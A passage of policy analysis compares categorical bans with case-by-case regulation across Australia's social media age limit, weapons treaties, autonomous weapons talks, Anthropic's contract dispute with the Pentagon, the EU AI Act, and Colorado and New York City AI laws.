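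### Australia's limit at sixteen

Australia has gone further than any American state. Since 10 December 2025, platforms including Instagram, TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube have had to take reasonable steps to stop anyone under 16 from holding an account. Parents cannot consent on a child's behalf. Companies that fail to comply can be fined up to A$49.5 million, but children and parents face no penalty.

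Australia's law sets a fixed minimum age but holds companies to a duty of care in enforcing it, which closes the main loophole in the American privacy act. An American platform benefits from not knowing that a user is 12, whereas a platform in Australia would break the law if it made no effort to find out. The old approach had not worked in Australia either. In a survey by the country's online safety regulator, about 80 percent of children aged 8 to 12 had used at least one social media service in 2024, although most services already set their minimum age at 13.

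In January 2026 the Australian government announced that companies had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts that they believed belonged to children under 16. That is more than one account for every Australian child between 8 and 15, which is strong evidence that the platforms responded. It is weaker evidence that children stopped using them, because some children had several accounts, some accounts had been idle, and a child who lost one could open another with a false age or borrow a parent's. Repeated surveys of what children use would be a better test than the companies' own counts.

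Age checks are also least reliable close to the limit. Software that estimates age from a face can easily tell a 9-year-old from a 30-year-old, but it often errs by a year or two, enough to confuse a 15-year-old with a 17-year-old. A platform that sets the software strictly will lock out many 16- and 17-year-olds, and one that sets it loosely will admit many 14- and 15-year-olds. The case for a limit at 16 doesn't depend on how well the software works, but what counts as a reasonable step does. Opponents have therefore challenged the law on other grounds as well. In late 2025 Reddit and a campaign group, the Digital Freedom Project, challenged it in the High Court, relying on the freedom of political communication that Australian judges find implied in the constitution.

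## Weapons: treaty bans under military pressure

Courts have decided whether most internet age limits survive, but no court can strike down a treaty that bans a weapon, and usually none can enforce one. A government that regrets joining can give notice and leave. Five European governments left the ban on anti-personnel mines in 2025 and 2026, which is some of the strongest evidence against the claim that categorical rules last. No government has ever left the bans on blinding lasers and chemical weapons.

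### The test for each attack

The law of war regulates most weapons case by case. The 1977 First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires distinction and proportionality in every attack. Distinction means aiming only at fighters and military objects. Proportionality forbids an attack that the attacker expects to harm civilians excessively in relation to the military advantage. A commander who wants to shell a bridge beside a block of flats has to estimate how many residents might die and how much the bridge matters militarily. An attack that would be unlawful while the residents are home may become lawful once they leave.

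Neither duty names a technology, so neither has gone out of date, and the United States accepts both as binding custom although it never joined the protocol. But breaches are hard to prove. In 2011 judges at the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia convicted the Croatian general Ante Gotovina, partly over the shelling of towns in 1995. They treated shells that landed more than 200 metres from a known military target as evidence of an unlawful attack. The appeals judges found no support for the 200-metre limit, which the trial judges had added to a standard that gave them little to measure. This led them to acquit him in 2012, by three votes to two.

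A ban on a whole class of weapons removes the need to estimate civilian harm in each case. A state that has joined the chemical weapons ban may not fire sarin even at a bunker in an empty desert. Such a rule forbids some attacks that would harm no civilians, and generals will resent it most in a war where the banned weapon would have helped.

### Four bans compared

| Ban | Members in late 2026 | Withdrawals | Breaches by members | Military value when states agreed the ban |
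|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical weapons (1993) | 193 | None | Syria; several governments also accuse Russia | Falling, though large stocks remained |
| Blinding lasers (1995) | About 110 | None | None confirmed | Low, since no army relied on them |
| Anti-personnel mines (1997) | 162 | Five | Ukraine, and Yemen in 2011 | Disputed; the largest armies stayed out |
| Cluster munitions (2008) | About 110 | One | None confirmed | High for the largest armies, which stayed out |

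The laser ban is a protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that limits particular weapons through separate protocols. It covers lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently. Range-finders that can damage eyes by accident remain legal, as do "dazzlers" that blind people briefly. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, presents the ban as a model of early action in *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026), because states agreed it before the weapons spread. But for the same reason, the ban has faced little military pressure. The Pentagon cancelled its rifle-mounted laser in the autumn of 1995, and no army has since lost a battle because it lacked one, so the ban's perfect record may be mostly a selection effect.

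The chemical weapons ban has survived violations in war. Governments promised in 1925 not to use poison gas, but Iraq used it against Iranian soldiers and Kurdish civilians in the 1980s. The 1993 convention also banned making and keeping chemical weapons. It defines any toxic chemical as a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose, such as industry or medicine, and holds a type and quantity that fit that purpose. Chlorine is therefore legal for treating water but not for use in a bomb. The convention's lists of the most dangerous chemicals only determine what members must declare and open to inspectors.

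The definition by purpose mattered in 2018, when attackers used a Novichok nerve agent in the English city of Salisbury. No Novichok was on the convention's lists, so a ban on listed chemicals alone would not have covered it, just as the rules on BPA did not cover BPS. Under the convention's broader definition, it was already a chemical weapon. Members added Novichoks to the lists the following year. The drawback of defining weapons by purpose is that somebody has to prove what an owner intended, which is harder than checking a list.

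Enforcement has been the weak point. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, but international investigators later blamed its air force for attacks with sarin and chlorine. After Russia used its UN Security Council veto to end one investigation, the convention's members voted 82 to 24 to let their own inspectors assign blame. The ban still led members to destroy all the stocks they had declared, more than 72,000 tonnes, by July 2023. The two largest owners, the United States and Russia, had good reason to give theirs up, since troops with masks and suits can fight through gas and the wind can carry it back to the side that released it.

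The mine treaty inspired states to ban cluster munitions in 2008, according to the mine-clearance charity MAG. A cluster munition scatters dozens or hundreds of bomblets, and those that fail to explode lie in the ground like mines. During the negotiations, several governments wanted to exempt reliable models, such as the Israeli M85, whose bomblets supposedly failed less than 1 percent of the time. Researchers who examined M85 strikes in southern Lebanon found a failure rate of about 10 percent.

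The negotiators left failure rates out of the Convention on Cluster Munitions. They exempted munitions with fewer than ten bomblets if each bomblet weighs more than four kilograms, can detect a single target, and has electronic devices to destroy and disable itself. An inspector can check a bomblet's weight, but its measured failure rate depends on the soil and on who does the testing. The United States, which has not joined the treaty, still relied on a performance argument when it sent cluster shells to Ukraine in 2023. The Pentagon promised a failure rate of no more than 2.35 percent. At that rate, a thousand shells with 72 bomblets each would leave about 1,700 unexploded bomblets.

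In March 2025, Lithuania became the first country to leave the cluster munitions treaty. Estonia, Latvia, Finland and Poland had never joined it. Counting withdrawals therefore makes the cluster munitions ban look more durable than the mine ban, although the same countries objected to both.

### Leaving the mine treaty

In the mid-1990s, talks on mines within the CCW produced only modest limits because every state had to agree. In October 1996, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments to return to Ottawa in fourteen months to sign a complete ban, as Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026) recounts. In December 1997, 122 countries signed it. Members promise "never under any circumstances" to use, make, keep or transfer anti-personnel mines. They must destroy their stocks within four years and may not attach reservations, which are exceptions that a state can often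 claim when it joins a treaty. The United States, Russia and China did not join.

Members of the mine ban treaty have destroyed more than 55 million mines, and 32 countries have cleared all their known minefields. The number of countries with mine-contaminated land fell from 99 in 1999 to 57 in 2024.

Campaigners against anti-personnel mines argued mainly from the harm to civilians, but they also made a performance argument. A 1996 ICRC study of 26 conflicts found that the mines had never played a major part in deciding the outcome, and officers from many countries endorsed the study. The argument helped governments give up the weapon, but it also made the ban easier to challenge if mines seemed to work in a war.

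Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Ukraine's foreign ministry says Russia's mass use of anti-personnel mines gave the aggressor "an asymmetric advantage". In March 2025 the Baltic states and Poland recommended leaving the Mine Ban Treaty, and Finland followed in April. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines action needed to reinforce ban* (2025) lists the dates on which the five countries filed their withdrawal notices, each of which took effect six months later.

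| Country | Notice filed | Left the treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Finland | 10 July 2025 | 10 January 2026 |
| Poland | 20 August 2025 | 20 February 2026 |

The five countries that left the Mine Ban Treaty all border Russia, and all cited their security. According to Abramson's *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (2026), no other humanitarian disarmament treaty has lost so many members. At the members' meeting in December 2025, some delegations accepted that the five had real security concerns, while others denied that the mines were useful enough to justify the harm.

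The treaty still allows anti-vehicle mines, which can stop tanks, and this weakens the military case for anti-personnel mines. Armies reply that enemy engineers can lift anti-vehicle mines by hand unless anti-personnel mines are laid around them. ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) reports that mines and other leftover explosives killed or injured 6,929 people in 2025, 84 percent of them civilians, with the worst toll in Myanmar. These figures don't settle whether a country like Finland should use mines, because a fenced and mapped minefield on its border would probably do less harm than mines that militias scatter in a civil war. That might no longer hold if a war moved the border.

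Norway also borders Russia, but it stayed in the treaty. It had hosted the conference that settled the treaty's text, and its government publicly regretted Finland's decision. Fear of Russia was therefore not enough to make a country leave.

Members may not leave the treaty during an armed conflict, so in July 2025 Ukraine announced that it was suspending the treaty until the war ended. The other members rejected this because the treaty has no provision for suspension. *Landmine Monitor*, the campaign's annual report, later found that Ukraine had been laying anti-personnel mines. The wartime rule kept Ukraine formally a member but did not stop it from using mines. It also gave Ukraine's neighbours a reason to leave while they were still at peace.

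The treaty's rigidity may have made the departures more likely. The US Congress could suspend the Delaney Clause for saccharin alone, but Finland could not ask for an exception for one guarded stretch of border, so it had to keep the whole rule or leave. This fits the suggestion, drawn from Schelling, that flat bans are weakened less often in small ways but can fail all at once. In terms of the five fates, the five countries that left repealed the ban for themselves, while the treaty as a whole was only narrowed.

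Most members have stayed in the treaty. Landmine Monitor's *Major Findings* (2025) counted 166 before the departures took effect, and there are now 162. Lebanon, which has had far more recent experience of war than Finland, joined in 2026. The convention's president welcomed its decision as a "clear and timely message", according to the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention's *Lebanon Joins Global Anti-Landmine Treaty, Reinforcing International Norm in Challenging Times* (2026). Finland and Poland have left, but each had destroyed about a million mines and must now rebuild its stocks. Both plan to make millions, according to Euronews' *Nach Jahrzehnten des Verbots* (2026).

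The five countries also remain bound by an older CCW protocol that restricts mines without banning them. Mines that cannot destroy themselves must be kept in a marked, fenced area that soldiers watch. Mines scattered by aircraft or artillery must meet a performance standard. No more than one in ten may fail to self-destruct within 30 days, and no more than one in a thousand may still work after 120 days. An army that scattered 100,000 such mines could legally leave up to 10,000 that had not self-destructed after 30 days, and up to 100 that still worked after 120 days.

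Without a treaty to bind it, the United States changed its policy on anti-personnel mines four times between 2014 and 2025, each time by executive decision. President Obama limited their use to the Korean peninsula in 2014, President Trump lifted the limit in 2020, and President Biden restored it in 2022. In December 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth removed the limit again and let commanders decide where to use mines that disable themselves. Over the same period, 161 of the treaty's members kept the ban, though most of them faced no enemy likely to invade.

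### Machines that choose their targets

Governments also disagree over which kind of rule should apply to autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, made the best-known case for them in *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009). He argued that machines might come to obey the law of war better than soldiers do, even if they never obeyed it perfectly.

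Arkin cited a US Army survey of troops in Iraq in 2006. Fewer than half of the soldiers agreed that they should treat civilians with dignity and respect, and about one in ten admitted mistreating them. A robot does not panic or want revenge, and it can hold its fire for longer because it has no life to protect. Arkin designed an "ethical governor", a program that would check each proposed attack against coded rules and allow it only if the robot's orders required it and no prohibition applied.

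This is a performance argument, and Arkin accepted a moratorium only until machines could meet the standard. Critics doubted this would happen soon, since a robot would have to tell a fighter from a farmer with a rifle and notice when a wounded man is trying to surrender.

The harm a weapon does to civilians depends as much on where it is used as on its error rates. If 50 fighters hide in a town of 5,000 people, a weapon that recognises 95 percent of fighters and mistakes only 1 percent of civilians for them would pick out about 48 fighters and 50 civilians. The same error rates might be tolerable on a front line with hardly any civilians. A test showing that the weapon is better than a soldier in one place would therefore be weak evidence that it is better in the other.

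Opponents of autonomous weapons also argue that a machine should not decide to kill, however accurate it is. In a 2013 report, Christof Heyns, then the UN's expert on unlawful killings, wrote that if it is inherently wrong to let machines decide who lives, no level of technical competence could justify using them. The philosopher Peter Asaro had argued in 2012 that a person must weigh the reasons before taking a life, because the law requires judgment and not just a correct result.

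The usual objection to the principle is that human gunners often fire at map coordinates without judging anyone there. Its defenders reply that a commander chose that place and time and can stand trial for it. But a commander also chooses to launch an autonomous weapon, so the difference is partly one of degree and depends on how long and how widely the machine searches. Better sensors won't weaken the argument for the principle, but it has not persuaded the governments with the most to gain from the weapons.

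### The ICRC's mixed proposal

The ICRC wants a categorical ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, and restrictions on the rest by type of target, area, duration and scale. It also rejects the claim that advanced technology makes war less harmful, arguing that today's most technologically advanced conflicts have not had better results for civilians.

By July 2026, a group of government experts had drafted rules under the CCW that prohibited autonomous weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit as the law requires, and called for testing in realistic conditions. These rules look categorical, but applying them means testing whether each system is "adequately predictable and reliable". The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes adding two clearer rules. The first would ban any system that people trigger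 by their "presence, proximity or contact". The second would limit the remaining systems to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and radars.

The second line excludes objects that are military targets only because of their current use. The ICRC's example is a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a day. By the time an autonomous weapon finds it, the bus may be carrying schoolchildren. A tank doesn't change in this way, so a rule based on the target's nature removes one of the judgments that machines are least able to make.

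The ICRC gives several reasons for the first line, and some are more durable than others. It finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons would not risk killing wounded or surrendering people. Better software could weaken that argument. Its other reasons are that police forces might adopt the weapons and that criminals and armed groups might acquire them. More accurate weapons would make those dangers worse.

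The first line is worded much like the 1997 treaty's definition of an anti-personnel mine. A mine is in effect the crudest autonomous weapon, since whoever steps on it sets it off. Countries that left the mine treaty to defend their borders would therefore have a reason to resist this ban or to leave it later.

### The review conference of November 2026

The CCW's 128 members met in Geneva in November 2026 to decide whether to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding treaty or were open to negotiating one. The United States preferred voluntary norms. Russia argued that the law of war already covers the weapons, which amounts to a preference for judging attacks case by case.

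Decisions under the CCW need consensus, so either Russia or the United States could block a treaty alone. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028 began the week of talks with majority support. By about 2 a.m. on Saturday, the last night of the talks, the wording had become "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", and by 3:30 a.m. the delegates had replaced the first with "elaborate" and deleted the second.

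The experts will draft this instrument in 2027 and 2028, before governments decide whether it should be binding. The Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference called this a "significant step forward", while the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate. Løvold, who favours a treaty, concludes that supporters will have to pursue one elsewhere.

The campaign against landmines moved outside the consensus process in 1996 and got a complete ban within fourteen months, but the United States, Russia and China did not join. A treaty on autonomous weapons made the same way would probably also lack the countries building the most advanced ones. The protocol on blinding lasers shows that consensus can produce a ban that major powers join, at least for a weapon they don't much want, and few governments would now describe autonomous weapons that way.

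### Anthropic and the Pentagon

While diplomats argued over a treaty, the American company Anthropic tried to set similar limits in a contract. It had loosened its terms for national security customers but kept two prohibitions. They barred the use of its AI model, Claude, for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a blog summary of the court's opinion.

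In January 2026 Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. The phrase replaces a flat prohibition with whatever the Pentagon thinks the law allows. US law doesn't ban autonomous weapons. The Pentagon's own policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but the Pentagon can rewrite that policy. On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept the new term. Amodei refused two days later.

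In a public statement, Amodei defended the two prohibitions on different grounds. He made a performance argument against fully autonomous weapons, saying that current AI systems were not reliable enough to attack targets without a human in control, but he conceded that such weapons might one day prove important for defence. He opposed mass surveillance of Americans because he considered it incompatible with democratic values. Both prohibitions had the same form in the contract, but by his own account the one on weapons might someday lose its justification.

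On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that the use of Claude in the Pentagon's systems posed a "significant supply chain risk". Three days later the department ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. Hegseth relied on a 2018 law that Congress wrote to keep dangerous suppliers out of government systems.

Anthropic challenged the decision in two courts and got opposite results. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reports in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that in August a federal court in California found a parallel designation under a different law to be unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the designation under the 2018 law, two to one. The majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view that Claude was a security risk, and accepted the argument that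 the risk lay in Anthropic's ability to influence its models. But a supplier that cannot influence its model has little means of enforcing a ban on particular uses of it.

The courts applied different laws, so their rulings do not directly contradict each other. One asked whether the government had punished speech, and the other whether it had enough reason to exclude a supplier. In October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports its argument that the panel's ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and that he had skipped the notice Congress required. Anthropic also warned that the ruling exposes companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Morse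 (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed three major pro-executive panel rulings since 2018.

Neither court struck out the two prohibitions, and Anthropic did not drop them. Like the mine treaty after member states left it, the prohibitions have the same wording but no longer bind the party they were most needed to restrain. If Anthropic wins, the Pentagon will have to remove the label, but it can still buy from a company that accepts "any lawful use".

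## AI laws that contain both kinds of rule

Comparisons between bans and case-by-case duties usually involve separate laws, passed by different people in different decades. The EU's AI Act removes some of those differences because the same legislators put both kinds of rule into it in 2024. Article 5 bans a list of practices. A much longer part allows "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, if their makers manage the risks and test the product. In 2026, lawmakers postponed the high-risk part and added to the bans. Colorado and New York City had also passed laws on automated decisions that combine both kinds of rule. Colorado repealed most of its law before it took effect, and New York City has hardly enforced its own.

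### The bans in Article 5

Article 5 of the EU AI Act originally banned eight practices. The bans have applied since 2 February 2025, and authorities can fine a company up to €35 million or 7 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) explain how officials should interpret each ban.

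| Banned practice | What officials still have to judge | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulating or deceiving people | Whether it is likely to cause significant harm | None |
| Exploiting age, disability or hardship | Whether it is likely to cause significant harm | None |
| Social scoring | Whether the resulting treatment is out of context or disproportionate | None |
| Predicting that a person will commit a crime | Whether the prediction rests solely on profiling or personality | Support for a human assessment based on facts |
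| Building face databases by scraping | Whether the scraping was untargeted | None |
| Inferring emotions at work or in education | Whether the software infers an emotion | Medical and safety uses |
| Inferring race, politics, religion or sexuality from biometric data | Whether the software infers such a trait | Labelling or filtering lawfully acquired data |
| Live face recognition by police in public | Whether a listed purpose makes it necessary | Some victims, threats and suspects |

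Several of these bans are categorical only in name. A chatbot that deceives its users breaks the ban on manipulation only if it is likely to cause significant harm, so someone has to estimate the harm. To use live face recognition, police need a national law that permits it and prior approval from a judge or an independent authority, so that ban works more like a licensing requirement. The academic chapter *Prohibited AI Practices under the EU AI Act* (2025) divides the bans into absolute and relative ones.

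The Commission's guidelines tell officials that applying any part of Article 5 takes a case-by-case assessment. Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, repeats the phrase in *Prohibited practices*. For most of the bans, though, this means deciding whether a system belongs to the banned class. With scraping, officials ask whether a tool collected faces indiscriminately or looked for particular people, such as one wanted criminal. A company that collected them indiscriminately can't defend itself by showing that its matches are accurate or useful. It also can't avoid the ban by collecting one group's faces after another until it has everybody's.

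### How the high-risk duties work

The high-risk rules also begin by classifying systems. One list in the Act names uses in fields such as hiring, education, credit and policing. Another covers AI built into products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices and toys. A provider can exempt a system on the first list if the system does only a minor job, such as a narrow procedural task, but the provider must write down its reasons and register the system in an EU database.

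Once a system is in the class, its provider must assess it case by case. The provider has to identify the foreseeable risks and reduce them until it can judge the remaining risk acceptable. It must also check its training data for errors and bias, test the system against measures it chose beforehand, document the results, and design the system so that a person can oversee it. Most providers of stand-alone systems then certify their own compliance. The Act sets no numerical limit for acceptable risk. Europe's standards bodies were supposed to supply the detail, and a company that follows an official standard is presumed to comply.

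Suppose a firm sells software that ranks job applicants and finds that it places women slightly below equally qualified men. The firm can retrain the software, test it again and sell it if the remaining gap is small enough. If no standard defines "small enough", the firm has to decide for itself, and a regulator may later disagree. A firm whose software reads applicants' emotions from their faces during interviews can't make it legal this way, because the ban on such software applies however small the gap is.

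The 2026 amendment lists the risks that the high-risk duties address: bias, unpredictable behaviour, poor accuracy, weak security and a lack of transparency (European Union, recital 37). Engineers can reduce nearly all of these, so the high-risk part of the Act rests almost entirely on performance arguments, and a product that performs well can meet its requirements.

### A doubt about accuracy becomes a ban

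The ban on emotion recognition also owes much to a performance argument. The Commission's first draft in 2021 treated most emotion recognition as low or minimal risk. The campaigners Marda and Jakubowska objected, citing a British regulator's warning that the tools may never work and iBorderCtrl, an EU-funded project that tried to tell from travellers' faces whether they were lying about their immigration claims. In 2023 the European Parliament voted to ban emotion recognition in policing, border control, workplaces and schools. Negotiations with national governments narrowed the ban to workplaces and schools.

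If doubts about the science had determined the scope of the EU AI Act's ban on emotion recognition, the ban would be wider, because a face scanner is no more reliable in a police station than in an office. Caso's *In the name of security (against science)* (2025) calls the result a dangerous reversal of the precautionary principle. Biometric Update's *Is the EU AI Act leaving a backdoor for emotion recognition* describes a similar complaint from an anonymous EU civil servant. The imbalance of power, which the Act's preamble also mentions, doesn't explain the boundary either, because police have more power over a suspect than a shop has over a cashier. A more likely explanation is that the governments negotiating the Act were themselves possible buyers of the technology. The US Congress drew the same line when it restricted lie detectors.

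Lawmakers turned a doubt about emotion recognition into a categorical ban and left officials to define what it covers. Under the guidelines, a broadcaster may count how often its newsreaders smile, but software that concludes a newsreader is happy is inferring an emotion. The ban covers only inferences from biometric data, such as a face or a voice, so an employer who wants to know which workers are angry could analyse their emails instead, much as manufacturers replaced BPA with BPS.

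Industry complained that the EU AI Act's ban on emotion AI catches harmless uses. Business Reporter's *The ban of the EU's AI Act on emotion AI* gives the example of Michel Valstar, whose company makes such software. He feared that the ban would stop hospitals from using it to train doctors in bedside manner. The European Commission partly met that objection in its guidelines by allowing staff to use the tools for their own training, provided the results don't reach the people who decide on promotions. The guidelines don't bind the courts, so a judge could still read the ban more strictly.

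If emotion recognition systems became reliable, their makers could soon argue for repealing the ban, because the Act requires the Commission to review its list of bans every year. But when lawmakers first reopened the Act, nobody in authority proposed shortening the list.

### The amendment of July 2026

In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the high-risk duties. The first were due to start the following August, before some countries had set up authorities to enforce them. Parliament adopted the agreed text on 16 June 2026 (European Parliament, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026) by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2026). The amendment, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, entered into force on 27 July, six days before the first deadline.

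The law firm Cooley (2026) lists what the amendment changed and what it left alone, which allows a comparison of the two kinds of rule.

| Provision | Form | Started before the amendment? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 5 bans | Mostly categorical | Yes | Kept, and two added |
| Staff knowledge of AI | Case by case | Yes | Softened |
| Duties on general-purpose models | Largely case by case | Yes | Unchanged |
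| Telling people they are talking to a chatbot | Categorical | No | Unchanged |
| Marking AI-generated content, for systems already on sale | Mostly categorical | No | Delayed 4 months |
| Registering self-exempted systems | Categorical | No | Kept, but simplified |
| High-risk duties, stand-alone systems | Case by case | No | Delayed 16 months, to 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk duties, AI in products | Case by case | No | Delayed 12 months, to 2 August 2028 |

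The amendment delayed case-by-case duties the longest and expanded the bans. But the duties on general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, don't fit this pattern. Developers of the most powerful models, which the Act identifies mainly by the computing power used in training, have to assess and reduce risks that depend on the particular model. The amendment didn't weaken these duties, and it strengthened the EU's AI Office, which enforces them. It also gave makers of existing image and text generators more time to comply with a fairly mechanical duty to mark their output.

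Whether a provision had already taken effect is a better guide to whether it lasted than the kind of rule it was. Among those that had taken effect, only the duty on staff knowledge was weakened. Companies previously had to ensure a sufficient level of knowledge. They now have to take measures to support it, but need not guarantee that any employee reaches a particular level. Among the provisions that had not yet taken effect, only the chatbot notice was left unchanged.

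Lawmakers also had to choose between a conditional and a fixed start date for the high-risk duties. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) explains that the Commission wanted the duties to begin six or twelve months after it had confirmed that standards and other compliance tools were ready. Parliament and the member states rejected this and chose fixed dates. Under the Commission's plan, an industry that wanted more time could have argued that the tools were still inadequate, and its opponents would have had to argue that they were ready. With a fixed date, the industry has to ask for a new law. That is harder, although the industry had just done it to escape an earlier fixed date.

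The delay will last longer for many products than the new dates suggest. A company that lawfully sells one copy of a hiring tool before 2 December 2027 can go on selling the same model afterwards without meeting the high-risk duties, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that systems intended for public authorities have to comply by August 2030. A private employer could keep using an old tool indefinitely, so the exemption rewards companies that release products before the deadline and then avoid significant design changes.

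Machinery makers also won a narrowing of the Act, whose high-risk duties no longer apply to them directly. The Commission must write equivalent requirements into the separate law on machinery by August 2028. Parliament had wanted the same change for all the regulated products on the list, according to Cuatrecasas, but the final text limited it to machinery.

The two new bans, on intimate images made without consent and on child sexual abuse material, moved much faster. They were not in the Commission's proposal. The member states and Parliament each put forward a version in March 2026, and the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026) announced on 2 December that the bans had taken effect. That took nine months, while the high-risk duties, which the Commission proposed in 2021, had still not begun. The bans still depend partly on a judgment about each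 product's safeguards.

### Colorado's duty of care

Colorado passed the first broad AI law in the United States in May 2024. It covered systems that were a substantial factor in decisions in areas such as jobs, loans, insurance and health care. Companies that made or used these systems had to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Companies that used them also had to run a risk-management programme, assess each system's impact every year and tell people when software was helping to make decisions about them.

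Governor Jared Polis signed the law but immediately asked for changes. Legislators failed to agree on any in the 2025 regular session. In a special session that August, they agreed only to move the law's start date from 1 February to 30 June 2026 (Greenberg Traurig, *Colorado Delays Comprehensive AI Law With Further Changes Anticipated*, 2025). A working group appointed by the governor then drafted a replacement, and the legislature adopted it almost word for word.

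In April 2026, while work on a replacement was under way, Elon Musk's company xAI sued, claiming that Colorado's AI law violated the rights to free speech and equal protection. The Justice Department moved to join the case. A federal court blocked enforcement on 27 April (Scace, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, 2026). The state's attorney general had requested the pause jointly with xAI, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). The House passed the replacement by 57 votes to 6 (PPC Land, *Colorado passes SB 26-189*, 2026), and Governor Polis signed it on 14 May. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, which amounts to a second postponement.

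The Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) describes the new act as repealing and re-enacting the old provisions, so a count of surviving laws could record the old law as either surviving or repealed, although its parts fared very differently.

| Provision of the 2024 law | In the 2026 law |
|---|---|
| Reasonable care to prevent discrimination | Removed |
| Yearly impact assessments | Removed |
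| Risk-management programme | Removed |
| Reporting discrimination to the attorney general | Removed |
| Notice before and after a decision | Kept, in a simpler form |
| Correction of wrong personal data | Kept, but only after an unfavourable decision |
| Appeal to a human | Kept, where commercially reasonable |

Under the old law, a Denver warehouse that used software to rank job applicants would have had to investigate whether the rankings were biased and act on any bias it found. Under the new law, it must tell applicants that it uses the software. If it rejects an applicant, it must explain the decision and the software's part in it within 30 days. The applicant can correct false data and ask for a person to reconsider the decision. The new law does not require the employer to find out whether the software ranks one group below another.

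Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* (2026) describes the change as a move from risk frameworks to "bright-line rules". The change is the best evidence for categorical rules in AI law so far, because one legislature removed duties that called for judgment and kept those a company can meet by following a checklist. The description is slightly too simple, because the new law still calls for some judgment. It applies only where software "materially influences" a decision, and whether human review is commercially reasonable will vary between employers. The attorney general also has to write rules on the notices that follow an unfavourable decision.

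The provisions that survived were also cheap to comply with. A link on a job application can satisfy the notice duty, whereas an impact assessment takes specialists. EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) points out that the new law exempts many of the industries likely to use such software, and that people whose rights a company violates can't sue under it. The attorney general usually has to give a company 60 days to fix a problem before acting, a requirement that expires in 2030. Industry can easily accept a flat rule with these limits, so its survival won't show much about the strength of flat rules.

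The 2024 law met four of the five fates within two years. Legislators postponed, narrowed and repealed it, and the attorney general agreed not to enforce it. The repeal came before a court could rule on the fifth, annulment. Federal opposition probably mattered as much as the law's form, since the White House had singled out the act and the child-safety exemption did not cover it.

### New York City's audits

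New York City's law on hiring software, Local Law 144 of 2021, requires a performance test but does not require the software to pass it. An employer that uses an automated tool to screen candidates must have an independent auditor check it for bias every year, publish a summary of the results and notify candidates at least ten business days before using it. The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of each sex, race and ethnicity, but the audit does not cover age or disability.

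The main measure under Local Law 144 is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group selected most often. If a tool advances 100 of 200 men and 45 of 150 women, the rates are 50 and 30 percent, and the impact ratio for women is 0.6. US regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination. The law allows the employer to publish the 0.6 and keep using the tool. But a rejected candidate could cite the number in a lawsuit under older discrimination laws, which gives the employer a reason not to publish it.

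The city began enforcement in July 2023, after two postponements that year, with rules that narrowed the law to tools whose output outweighs every other factor or overrides a person's judgment. The employer decides whether its tool fits that description, so it can often avoid having to audit or publish anything by concluding that managers make the real decisions.

For the 2024 study *Null Compliance*, Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers for the required documents. The students found audit reports from 18 employers (about 5 percent) and notices to candidates from 13 (about 3 percent). Wright and colleagues called the result "null compliance" because a missing report doesn't prove a breach. The employer may not use such a tool, may have decided that the law doesn't cover it, or may be ignoring the law.

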